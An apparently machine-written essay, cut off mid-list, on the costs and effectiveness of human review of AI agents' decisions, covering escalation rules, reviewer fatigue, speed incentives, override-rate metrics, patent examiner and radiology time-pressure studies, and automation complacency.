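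Sending one more decision to a person adds h − a to the cost and removes an expected penalty of λ × p, so escalation lowers the total cost when λ × p is greater than h − a. This is the break-even rule with a catch rate of 100%. To account for reviewers who miss errors, a deployer could add λ × (1 − d) × R to the cost, where R is the number of wrong decisions that reach a reviewer. Escalation would then lower the total cost only when λ × p × d is greater than h − a.

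*The Stochastic Gap* applies its escalation rule to 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. A simulated agent learned from the earlier cases, then chose the most common next step at each stage of the later ones. A choice counted as wrong if the company's records showed a different step. As the researchers loosened the rule, decisions sent to a person fell from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, and the share of cases completed without an autonomous error fell from 55.6% to 45.2%.

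Suppose each escalation costs $2 more than an autonomous decision. The looser rule saves $2.24 per case, but about ten more cases in a hundred go wrong. The saving is worthwhile only if a failed case costs less than about $22. That might be true if the failure is that the agent did the steps in an unusual order, but probably not if it paid the wrong supplier.

### When more review makes reviewers worse

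The calculations so far assume that each review costs the same and that reviewers are equally good however many reviews they do. In practice, reviewers have limited time. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a charge for how much each minute of review delays other work. A review that costs $2 in wages can therefore cost much more when there is a backlog. In the paper's model, reviewers should skip drafts below a certain level of risk and spend longer on the rest as the risk rises.

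When errors can spread, there is a stronger case for human review. In a model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because the agent builds on its earlier mistakes. For a low-stakes agent whose harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the best policy in the model is to review about a fifth of actions. If errors didn't spread, it would be to review none.

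When reviewers can't do every worthwhile review, Yu and colleagues show that the deployer should choose those with the largest expected saving. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) developed a method for assigning fraud cases among several people with limited capacity in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. For systems that must also meet strict error limits, Lonkar adds that the deployer should not let the system act without review if no escalation rule satisfies both those limits and the reviewers' capacity.

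Fatigue can make human reviews less accurate, while a capacity limit only restricts how many reviews people can do. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This drop means more false alarms, which are like wrongful rejections of an agent's proposals, but it doesn't by itself mean that the radiologists missed more cancers.

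Mou and colleagues designed a system that sends fewer cases to a person whose recent accuracy has dropped. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead track how many cases the person has already handled. They assume that people improve during a short warm-up and then get worse as they tire. Both systems outperformed methods that treat human accuracy as constant, but the experts in both sets of tests were simulated.

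If reviewers tire in this way, each extra review makes them less likely to catch problems in later reviews. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the effect on approvals for a coding agent.

1. Turan collected 125 possible actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The 83 actions in the last two groups counted as dangerous.
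2. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.
3. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of reviews reached a set capacity. The catch rate then fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reached this minimum at the 65th review.
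4. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because nobody reviewed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer capacity | Escalation rate with the least harm | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when all were escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
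| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, harm was lowest when the reviewer saw some but not all of the actions. With a capacity of 25, the share of dangerous actions that got through was 42% at the best escalation rate, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything.

The simulation had no human reviewers, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. Turan calls the finding "a modeling result about a plausible model". If the simulated reviewer never tired, reviewing everything would let no dangerous actions through, so the advantage of reviewing less comes entirely from the assumed curve. If the reviewer tired more slowly or took breaks, the best review rate could be closer to 100%. The simulation supports the claim that more review can be less safe, but it can't show how often this happens or at what workload.

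The best rates in the table are also unsuitable as targets because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, compared with 1% in the earlier example. The labels were one person's judgement, and three language-model personas that labelled the same actions agreed with one another only moderately. A deployer would need to measure its own catch rates at different workloads to find the right level of review.

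The table also supports giving reviewers more capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who saw everything let 39% of dangerous actions through, slightly fewer than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 at the best escalation rate. Under Turan's assumptions, doubling capacity therefore improves safety slightly more than finding the best escalation rate, and doing both cuts the share that gets through to 22%.

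## What goes wrong when only the cost of review is counted?

A deployer can log how many minutes a reviewer spends on a case, but it has no automatic record of how carefully the reviewer looked. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard economic analysis of jobs with this imbalance, examines how an employer should pay someone with several duties when it can measure only some of them.

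### A bonus for speed

Applied to review, their model has a reviewer who divides attention between speed (v), which clears cases, and scrutiny (s), which finds errors. The employer pays

pay = fixed wage + b × measured speed

and chooses the bonus rate, b. The simplest version makes four assumptions:

1. The employer can measure speed, at least roughly, but cannot measure scrutiny.
2. Effort depends only on the total, s + v, so an hour of either is equally tiring.
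3. People willingly do some work without a bonus. Up to that point they don't mind how they divide their time, and they follow instructions.
4. The employer values both speed and scrutiny, but work done with no scrutiny is worth nothing to it.

A bonus for speed rewards only the hours a reviewer spends on speed, though scrutiny takes the same effort. Suppose a reviewer is happy to work six hours a day, and the employer asks for two hours on speed and four on scrutiny. On a fixed wage, the reviewer complies. With a bonus of $5 for each hour on speed, the reviewer can earn another $20 a day by moving the four hours of scrutiny to speed, without working any harder. Any bonus above zero has this effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus under these assumptions is zero, even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income.

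The fourth assumption is extreme, since most employers would get some value from a quick look. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general result. If the employer can measure speed accurately, the best bonus is

b = value of one more unit of speed − k × value of one more unit of scrutiny

where k is the scrutiny that the reviewer gives up for each extra unit of speed. If clearing one more case is worth $5 and costs scrutiny worth $4, the best bonus is $1. If the lost scrutiny is worth $5 or more, the employer should pay no bonus at all. But k can also be negative. A reviewer who learns the refund policy thoroughly may become both faster and more accurate, and a bonus for speed then encourages scrutiny too.

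Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can better specify and monitor quality. Taobao's pay scheme had both kinds of incentive, since it rewarded quality only on chats the agent couldn't take.

Under the model, an employer could also keep a speed bonus by starting to measure scrutiny, for instance with seeded test cases, or by splitting the job, so that one person earns a bonus for gathering order histories and another earns a fixed wage for deciding refunds. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that a split isn't always possible, because a worker may be able to trade care for speed within a single task. Whatever the pay scheme, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers be able to override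 without a throughput metric harming their careers.

### Goodhart's law

The multitask model describes one way Goodhart's law can operate. According to the economist Charles Goodhart (2006), in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, a pattern seen in past data will usually break down once someone tries to use it for control. While reviewers set their own pace, a short review usually means an easy case, so a falling average review time may be good news. Once managers set a target for review time, a short review may also mean that the reviewer never opened the order history.

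The Gresham College lecture *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial company that tied helpline staff's bonuses to the minutes they spent on each query. Staff soon learned to hit the target quite accurately. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how easily people can control this particular number.

The harm from optimizing a measure depends on what the measure leaves out. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the strong form is more likely when the gap between the measure and the true goal is occasionally very large. Review time may be such a measure, because most skipped checks do no harm but a few could do a great deal.

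### A falling override rate

A target can also distort the evidence that managers use to judge whether review is worthwhile. Suppose an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, and a person reviews every case for t minutes. Assume that the catch rate is

catch rate = 1 − e^(−t/2)

so the first minute finds the most errors and each later minute finds fewer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe this as a common way to model the return on checking. If reviewers never reject good work, the override rate is 2% times the catch rate. The last column of the table assumes that a reviewer costs $35 an hour and that each missed error costs $200.

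| Minutes per review | Catch rate | Override rate | Errors missed per 1,000 cases | Net benefit of review per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 1.26% | 7.4 | $1,360 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.79% | 12.1 | $990 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.44% | 15.6 | $590 |

The manager sees the override rate fall by about two-thirds. The rate would have fallen just as much if reviewers had kept their two minutes and the agent's error rate had dropped from 2% to 0.7%. A manager who believes the agent has improved has a reason to cut review time again. That lowers the override rate further, to zero if review stops entirely.

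The second cut also lets through more errors per minute saved than the first. The first saves 1,000 minutes per 1,000 cases and lets through 4.8 more errors, while the second saves 500 minutes and lets through another 3.4. At $200 per missed error, the best review time would be about two and a half minutes, so the original two minutes were already slightly too short.

The override rate is still useful because multiplying it by the cost of an error gives the benefit of review as people currently do it, which the break-even rule requires. For a half-minute review, that benefit is 88 cents per case, compared with 29 cents in wages. But the override rate doesn't measure how much more a longer review would catch.

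To find out, the manager needs an independent measure of the agent's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends comparing this rate with the override rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. In the example, dividing the override rate by the 2% error rate would show the catch rate falling from 63% to 22%. The exponential curve is an assumption, though, and real reviewers may lose less accuracy than it predicts when they have less time.

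### What an unchanged verdict means

Nomotic, which makes software for governing AI agents, encourages its users to read a low override rate as a sign of too much review. Its *Escalation Analytics Panel* describes a pie chart, "Escalation ROI", that divides escalations into valuable ones, where the reviewer changed the automated verdict, and "unnecessary" ones, where the reviewer left it unchanged. Nomotic recommends an override rate of 20% to 40% and advises users whose rate is below 10% to raise the threshold for escalation.

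In the refund shop's week, reviewers looked at 200 proposals. Nomotic's labels would apply as follows:

| Reviewer's decision | Nomotic's label | Proposal was right | Proposal was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | Unnecessary | 175 | 5 |
| Changed | Valuable | 5 | 15 |

In five of the "unnecessary" escalations, the reviewers missed an error, and in five of the "valuable" ones, they made a mistake. If they had missed five more errors, the change rate would have fallen from 10% to 7.5%, and Nomotic would have advised sending them fewer cases.

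A review can be informative even when it doesn't change the outcome. Before review, each of the shop's proposals had a 10% chance of being wrong. After a reviewer with a 75% catch rate approved it, the chance was 5 in 180, or 2.8%. That reduction is worth paying for when the refund is large. With a catch rate of 13.6%, approval would have lowered the chance of error only to about 9%. The value of an approval depends on the catch rate, which the pie chart doesn't show.

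A reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of how well a review finds defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

A target for the change rate also doesn't account for how much an error costs. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a month, 80 of the 1,000 riskiest actions were harmful. Reviewing those 1,000 and catching 60% of the harmful ones was worth $94,000 a month. Reviewers would have changed only 4.8% of the verdicts, so a deployer following Nomotic's advice would have cut some of these reviews.

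Nomotic does consider the seriousness of errors when its software determines whether to escalate. Nomotic's *Value of Information Escalation* describes an optional feature that scores each decision on how far the software's checks disagree, how little the agent is trusted and how serious a mistake would be. The feature escalates a decision only if its score exceeds the cost of interrupting a person, though the least trusted agents' decisions always get human review. The stakes therefore affect which cases reach a reviewer, but not whether Nomotic later calls the review unnecessary.

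Nomotic also monitors reviewers. Its *Bidirectional Drift Detection* warns that someone who approves at least 95% of escalations while spending less and less time on each is probably rubber-stamping, and the software can send the case to a second reviewer. Nomotic also writes that approving 93% of 500 decisions in two seconds each "is not oversight". But a reviewer who approves 93% will usually have a change rate of about 7%, which the analytics panel treats as a reason to escalate less. Review time helps distinguish a careless reviewer from a reliable agent, but a time target removes much of this information because careful reviewers also have to hurry.

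Judging reviewers by their approval rate alone can be unfair to good ones. Nomotic's escalation feature treats a reviewer as fatigued once their approval rate passes 85%, and by default doubles the calculated cost of sending them a case. A perfect reviewer at the refund shop would pass that threshold, because 90% of the proposals there were right and should have been approved.

Nomotic's advice would be sound if a deployer had established that its reviewers catch most errors and that the errors they miss do little harm. It might also help if reviewers had too many cases to read properly. Ghanem predicts, as a hypothesis to test, that when volume is high, checking a sample of an agent's actions afterwards will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Ghanem also limits the agent to actions that people can undo or that an independent check can verify.

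### Why the harm is missing from the accounts

The wages saved by cutting review show up in the next payroll. The resulting losses are harder to see, partly because serious errors are rare. Suppose the refund shop takes a minute off each of its 200 weekly reviews, and a $50,000 mistake then slips through once in 4,000 reviews instead of once in 10,000. Over a quarter, the shop saves about $1,500 in wages and adds about $19,500 to its expected losses. It also has a 52% chance of seeing no such mistake that quarter, which would make the cut look like a success.

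Some harm also appears late. A customer may dispute a refund weeks afterwards, and an auditor may find an overpayment only at the end of the year. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before any particular failure gets through. Meanwhile, reviewers may lose the skills they need to notice failures, so the catch rate may not fully recover even if the manager restores the old review times.

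Other losses fall outside the budget that pays for review. A customer wrongly denied a refund bears the loss, and an overpayment may go on the finance department's books while the customer-service manager gets credit for saving money on review. Reviewers also have their own interests. Huang and colleagues model workers who care about errors, but less than their employer does, and show that these workers can rationally check too little even if they are unbiased and understand the AI system.

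Suppose reviewers are paid by the case, so that each extra minute they spend on one costs them 58 cents in lost earnings. Under the earlier catch-rate formula, a deployer that loses $200 from a missed error would want them to spend two and a half minutes on each case. A reviewer who expected to lose $100 from a missed error would spend about one minute. A reviewer who expected to lose $58 or less would earn the most by not checking at all.

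### Competition between deployers

A manager who understands all this may still feel unable to pay for review if competitors don't. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to face "a significant competitive disadvantage" as AI systems get better and faster at business decisions. They also expect investors to favor companies that can expand without hiring, and people who resist the pressure to eventually lose out to those who don't.

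Kulveit and colleagues describe two forces that could strengthen this pressure. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Companies that expect to automate a task also have less reason to train people in it, so fewer people could review the work later. The researchers argue that such pressures across the economy, politics and culture could lead to a permanent loss of human influence. Their forecast is about systems far more capable than today's, and they don't measure what oversight currently costs companies.

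Careless companies can also lose money through liability, damage to their reputation and lost customers, but this puts them at a disadvantage only if they lose more than they save on review. The refund shop's reviewers cost $350 a week and stop 15 wrong proposals, or about $23 per error stopped. If each error would cost the shop $50, a competitor without reviewers saves $350 but loses $750. If customers bear most of the harm and the shop loses only $10 per error, the competitor comes out $200 ahead and can cut its prices.

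Competition therefore rewards less review when the review catches little or when someone else bears the losses from errors. The risk of losing customers is a strong deterrent if a company depends on repeat business and its customers can tell when it makes a mistake. Liability matters most when the loss is large enough to justify a claim and the victim can trace it to the company. Neither offers much protection against small losses spread over many people, or against harm to people who never learn that an agent was involved. Salesforce and Klarna changed course only after they noticed the problem.

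Kulveit and colleagues accept that boycotts, strikes, consumer choice and regulation influence companies today, but they expect these checks to weaken as people's work and spending become a smaller part of the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, says both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress slowed, companies that kept their reviewers would have to survive the disadvantage for less time, and regulators would have longer to respond.

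Regulators could make companies pay for more of the harm, but they also have to choose what to measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites research by Wu on rules that rely on a specific test, such as one using a crash-test dummy. Wu found that organizations without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly optimized for the test instead of the rule's broader purpose. If a law required only that a person approve a decision, deployers could comply by getting the quickest approval available.

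## Do reviewers make worse decisions when given less time?

The catch rates of 63% for a two-minute review and 39% for a one-minute review came from an assumed formula. The best evidence on whether that formula is realistic comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application when it promotes them. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) studied these promotions using data on 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

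Running out of time favors approval when examiners review patent applications, as it does when people review an agent's actions. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason to refuse it has to grant the patent.

### Promotions that cut the hours

Examiners' hours per application depend on their technical field and pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by 10% to 15%, so an examiner at grade 14 has about half as long as one at grade 7. The table gives the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the share of applications granted across all fields.

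| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Rise after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 11 | 35.1 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 12 | 31.6 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 | 27.5 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 13, with partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 16.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 14 | 23.4 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

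Examiners granted 68% of applications overall. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that halving review time raised the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The 9-point estimate comes from a smaller group of examiners who rose from grade 7 to grade 14 during the study.

Experienced examiners might be more lenient for reasons other than time. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared examiners with their earlier selves, which removes any lasting difference between strict and lenient people. Supervisors also assign applications within each technical group more or less at random, so a promoted examiner shouldn't receive better inventions. Because examiners spend different lengths of time in each grade, Frakes and Wasserman could also compare decisions by examiners with similar experience but different allotted hours. More than half of the effect remains in this comparison,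 shown in the last column of the table.

Grant rates between promotions also suggest that time was the cause. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion, then eventually fell while the allotted hours stayed the same. After nine years at grade 14, it was about 7 percentage points lower than at the start of that grade. If experience made examiners more lenient, the rate should have kept rising.

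Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners found 54.5% of the earlier patents and publications cited in a granted patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share was 4 points lower at grade 14 than at grade 7. Promoted examiners also based fewer of their rejections on obviousness, which takes especially long to argue because it requires piecing together several earlier documents. The extra patents were probably weak, since owners were 21 points less likely to renew a patent after four years if a grade-14 examiner had granted it than if a grade-7 examiner had.

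Lighter supervision could explain part of the rise, because the last two promotions also give examiners more authority to sign off on their own decisions. The grant rate rose after earlier promotions too, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks then as well. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell the most, as expected if examiners were short of time. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because an examiner who wanted to do less work might also drop the most laborious task first. The adjustment for experience also relies on examiners who stayed in a grade for several years, and those who were promoted quickly may have reacted differently.

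A higher grant rate also does not prove a higher error rate. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, which would make most of the additional patents mistakes. Testing that assumption requires a second opinion on the same inventions.

### A second opinion on drug patents

Frakes and Wasserman (2020, revised 2022), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, compared American patent decisions with those of the European Patent Office, which applies similar legal standards but spends more time on each application. Most American drug patents have a counterpart application in Europe, so a European refusal suggests, but doesn't prove, that the American examiner made a mistake by granting the patent.

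Less time did the most harm where checking was difficult. The study separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dosage or how a patient takes the drug. Secondary patents are harder to check because the examiner has to search more widely and the legal rules are less clear. The share of secondary patents whose twins won European approval was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before. For active-ingredient patents, the fall was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

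European approval was steady before the promotion, dropped straight after it, and returned to its earlier level by the end of the following year. Examiners may have learned to work within the shorter hours. They may also have been especially careful while hoping for promotion and relaxed once they had it, but Frakes and Wasserman found little relationship between an examiner's European approval rate and speed of promotion, which makes this explanation less likely. The drop was smaller when examiners could use a search that the European office had already done.

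In February 2010, the Patent Office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application, so the effect of time can be tested without relying on promotions. European approval of secondary patents then rose, while approval of active-ingredient patents showed no effect. This is good evidence that managers can improve review by giving reviewers more time.

### The return on more time

Frakes and Wasserman also estimated what would happen if the Patent Office spent 50% more time on one year's secondary drug applications (about 23,400).

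| Effect | Estimated value today |
|---|---|
| Pay and other costs for the extra hours | −$20 million |
| Lawsuits avoided | $32.2 million |
| Lower prices for people who would have bought the drugs anyway | $3.9 billion |
| Wider access to the drugs | $89.8 million |
| New drugs that companies no longer develop | Unknown |

The savings on lawsuits alone would probably cover the cost, though their 95% confidence interval runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million. Cheaper generic copies would also reach the market sooner, and the gain from lower prices would be much larger. With fewer weak patents, protection for an average drug would end 162 days earlier. Courts would have achieved about two-thirds of that reduction anyway, leaving 52 days per drug, or about 17 years in total across the 119 drugs approved in a typical year. Frakes and Wasserman assume that generic competition halves the price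 of a drug with annual sales of $748 million.

Most of the $3.9 billion is a transfer from drug companies to patients and insurers. Companies that expect to earn less may develop fewer drugs, and estimates of how many fewer vary. On a high estimate, the reform would lead to 1.1 fewer new drugs, and that loss would outweigh the gain from lower prices if each drug was worth at least $3.5 billion to society after research costs. On a low estimate, it would lead to 0.15 fewer drugs, and each drug would have to be worth at least $26 billion. Frakes and Wasserman do not settle whether the loss outweighs the gain.

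The calculation also relies partly on comparisons between pay grades, and it would overstate the return if examiners fully adapt to shorter hours within a year. Most of the benefits would fall outside the budget that pays for review, as at the refund shop.

### Reading scans at double speed

A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, far longer than anyone spends on an approval prompt. The time radiologists spend on a scan is closer to the time people spend reviewing agents. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes a pilot experiment by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues, in which five experienced radiologists read scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, about ten minutes per scan, and then in half the time. They made six major misses at normal speed and 16 at double speed. Five of the 16 were in the simplest scans, so haste affected easy cases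 too.

Five people and 22 major misses are too few for a reliable estimate of the effect's size. Two of the five made more mistakes than the others at both speeds, so the result depends heavily on who took part. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites a much lower estimate: doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. With that increase, six misses would become seven or eight, not 16.

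The same review mentions research in which errors rose significantly once radiologists read more than 20 body scans a day. In its own survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% read more than 20 scans in a four-hour shift. The 20-scan threshold is hard to apply elsewhere because scans differ in difficulty and a radiologist on a long shift is tired as well as hurried. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* reports a lack of scientific measures for radiologists' workload and reading speed. The evidence supports the view that rushing radiologists causes errors, but it doesn't provide a general figure for how many.

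Time limits can greatly reduce accuracy in other medical work. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors answered questions about obstetrics and gynecology cases without help from AI. Their accuracy was 73.2% with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit.

### Fewer readings in breast screening

If shorter reviews are worse, a deployer can still save time by doing fewer of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which applies the patent findings to the review of AI output, sets out the constraint:

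V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time reviewers have. If reviewers are fully occupied and V doubles, they have to halve the time they spend on each output or leave half unreviewed.

The best evidence for reducing the number of reviews comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. One group had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

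*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI group required 44% less reading work and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. If work means the number of readings, a cut of this size would result from having two radiologists read about 12% of mammograms and one read the rest, because the average mammogram would have 1.12 readings instead of two.

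Finding more cancers at screening could partly reflect the discovery of tumors that would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

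| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is within that limit. Because the interval includes zero difference, the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity did rise by a statistically significant amount, and the trial provides strong evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing more cancers.

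MASAI cut the number of readings and did not test the effect of telling radiologists to finish each one sooner. The radiologists also had the AI's marks to help them, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing which mammograms to read twice. A deployer that only cuts review times would be copying neither the marks nor the selection of cases for a second reading.

### Redirecting attention or shortening every review

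The earlier catch-rate formula, 1 − e^(−t/2), can illustrate the difference. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and a manager halves review time from 2,000 minutes to 1,000. Reviewers could spend one minute on every case. Or they could use a risk score to choose 250 cases for three-minute reviews and spend 20 seconds on each of the others.

| Use of reviewers' time | Total minutes | Errors caught, out of 20 |
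|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every case | 2,000 | 12.6 |
| One minute on every case | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| Longer reviews for 250 cases that contain 16 of the errors | 1,000 | 13.0 |
| Longer reviews for 250 cases that contain 5 of the errors | 1,000 | 6.2 |

Reviewers with a good risk score catch slightly more errors in half the time, but if the score is no better than chance, they catch fewer than if they had shortened every review equally.

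*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version of the AI used in MASAI to past Norwegian mammograms. The AI gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A second reading reserved for top scores would therefore have missed many of the cases in which a radiologist most needed help. This is one reason to keep at least one reader for the other mammograms.

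*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, measured how long radiologists spent on scans when an AI labelled some of them as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those scans and 30 seconds on scans without a label. When a safety-net alert prompted them to look again, the median was 99 seconds. The label may not have caused all of the difference between labelled and unlabelled scans, because scans labelled normal are probably easier and the study had no reading times for radiologists without AI.

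The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of scans that the AI labelled normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and 15% fewer women would have had to return for further tests. On these figures, reading many of the "normal" scans could be unnecessary. But this was a calculation from past data, and a hospital that stopped reading these scans would lose its chance to notice if the AI got worse.

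Better tools can also shorten reviews without making them less thorough. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages cut their review time by 24% to 34%, and they became more accurate. They saved time by finding the evidence faster, not because anyone had imposed a shorter time limit. A refund reviewer might save time in the same way if the order history appeared beside the agent's proposal.

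### Time pressure with AI advice

A person reviewing an AI agent's work sees a proposal that is usually right. This could make up for having less time, or it could lead the reviewer to stop checking. Recent experiments have found both effects to some extent.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they assessed half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

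| Measure | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgments that experts changed after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

With AI, the experts were more accurate under a countdown than they had been alone without one. The countdown didn't make them more likely to abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. With only 19 cases in each condition, these larger errors could be partly chance. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimate in general under the countdown, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists usually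 feel pressure from a pile of cases, not a countdown on each one.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found a similar pattern among 129 members of the public. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated AI that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They changed it in 17.7% of two-second trials and 14.8% of ten-second trials. Part of this difference arose because their first answers were worse at two seconds, so the AI disagreed with them more often.

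The AI helped people most when they had the least time. Giving them ten seconds instead of two raised final accuracy only from 77.6% to 79.8%. Accepting every AI answer would have given 92.3% accuracy, so in this task human review made the results worse at every time limit. This supports the view that some reviews are not worth doing.

The experiment is less informative about how well people catch the AI's errors, because the AI made only two in each time condition. Participants' accuracy fell after they saw a wrong answer, by 44% in two-second trials, 45% in five-second trials and 31% in ten-second trials. This is what we would expect if hurried people accept more errors, but the differences were not statistically significant.

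Researchers disagree about how consistently the wider evidence shows that time pressure increases reliance on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls that evidence robust enough to use as a test of a new measure of reliance. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed and cite work in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, also cites an experiment in which people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time to decide.

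People can also spend longer on a review without being more critical. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, yet tended to accept more of the AI's wrong advice. They may have spent the extra time persuading themselves that the AI was right. Setting a minimum review time could therefore slow approvals without improving them.

The pathology and face-matching experiments could understate how readily a hurried reviewer accepts an agent's mistake. In both, people formed their own judgment before they saw the AI's, whereas someone who answers an approval prompt usually sees the agent's proposal first and may never form an independent view.

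People also accept mistakes for reasons other than haste. Hua and colleagues note that people usually take five or six seconds to match two faces when they aren't rushed. Participants given ten seconds therefore had plenty of time, but many still gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

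## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss errors because they no longer expect to find any. Automation complacency is when people check an automated system less because they have come to expect it to be right. NASA was using "complacency" as a category for aircraft incidents by 1976, but psychologists did not produce the effect in an experiment until the early 1990s.

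### The complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centered and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while a program watched the gauges for faults. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an experiment of this kind with 24 people:

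1. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared on four gauges at unpredictable times.
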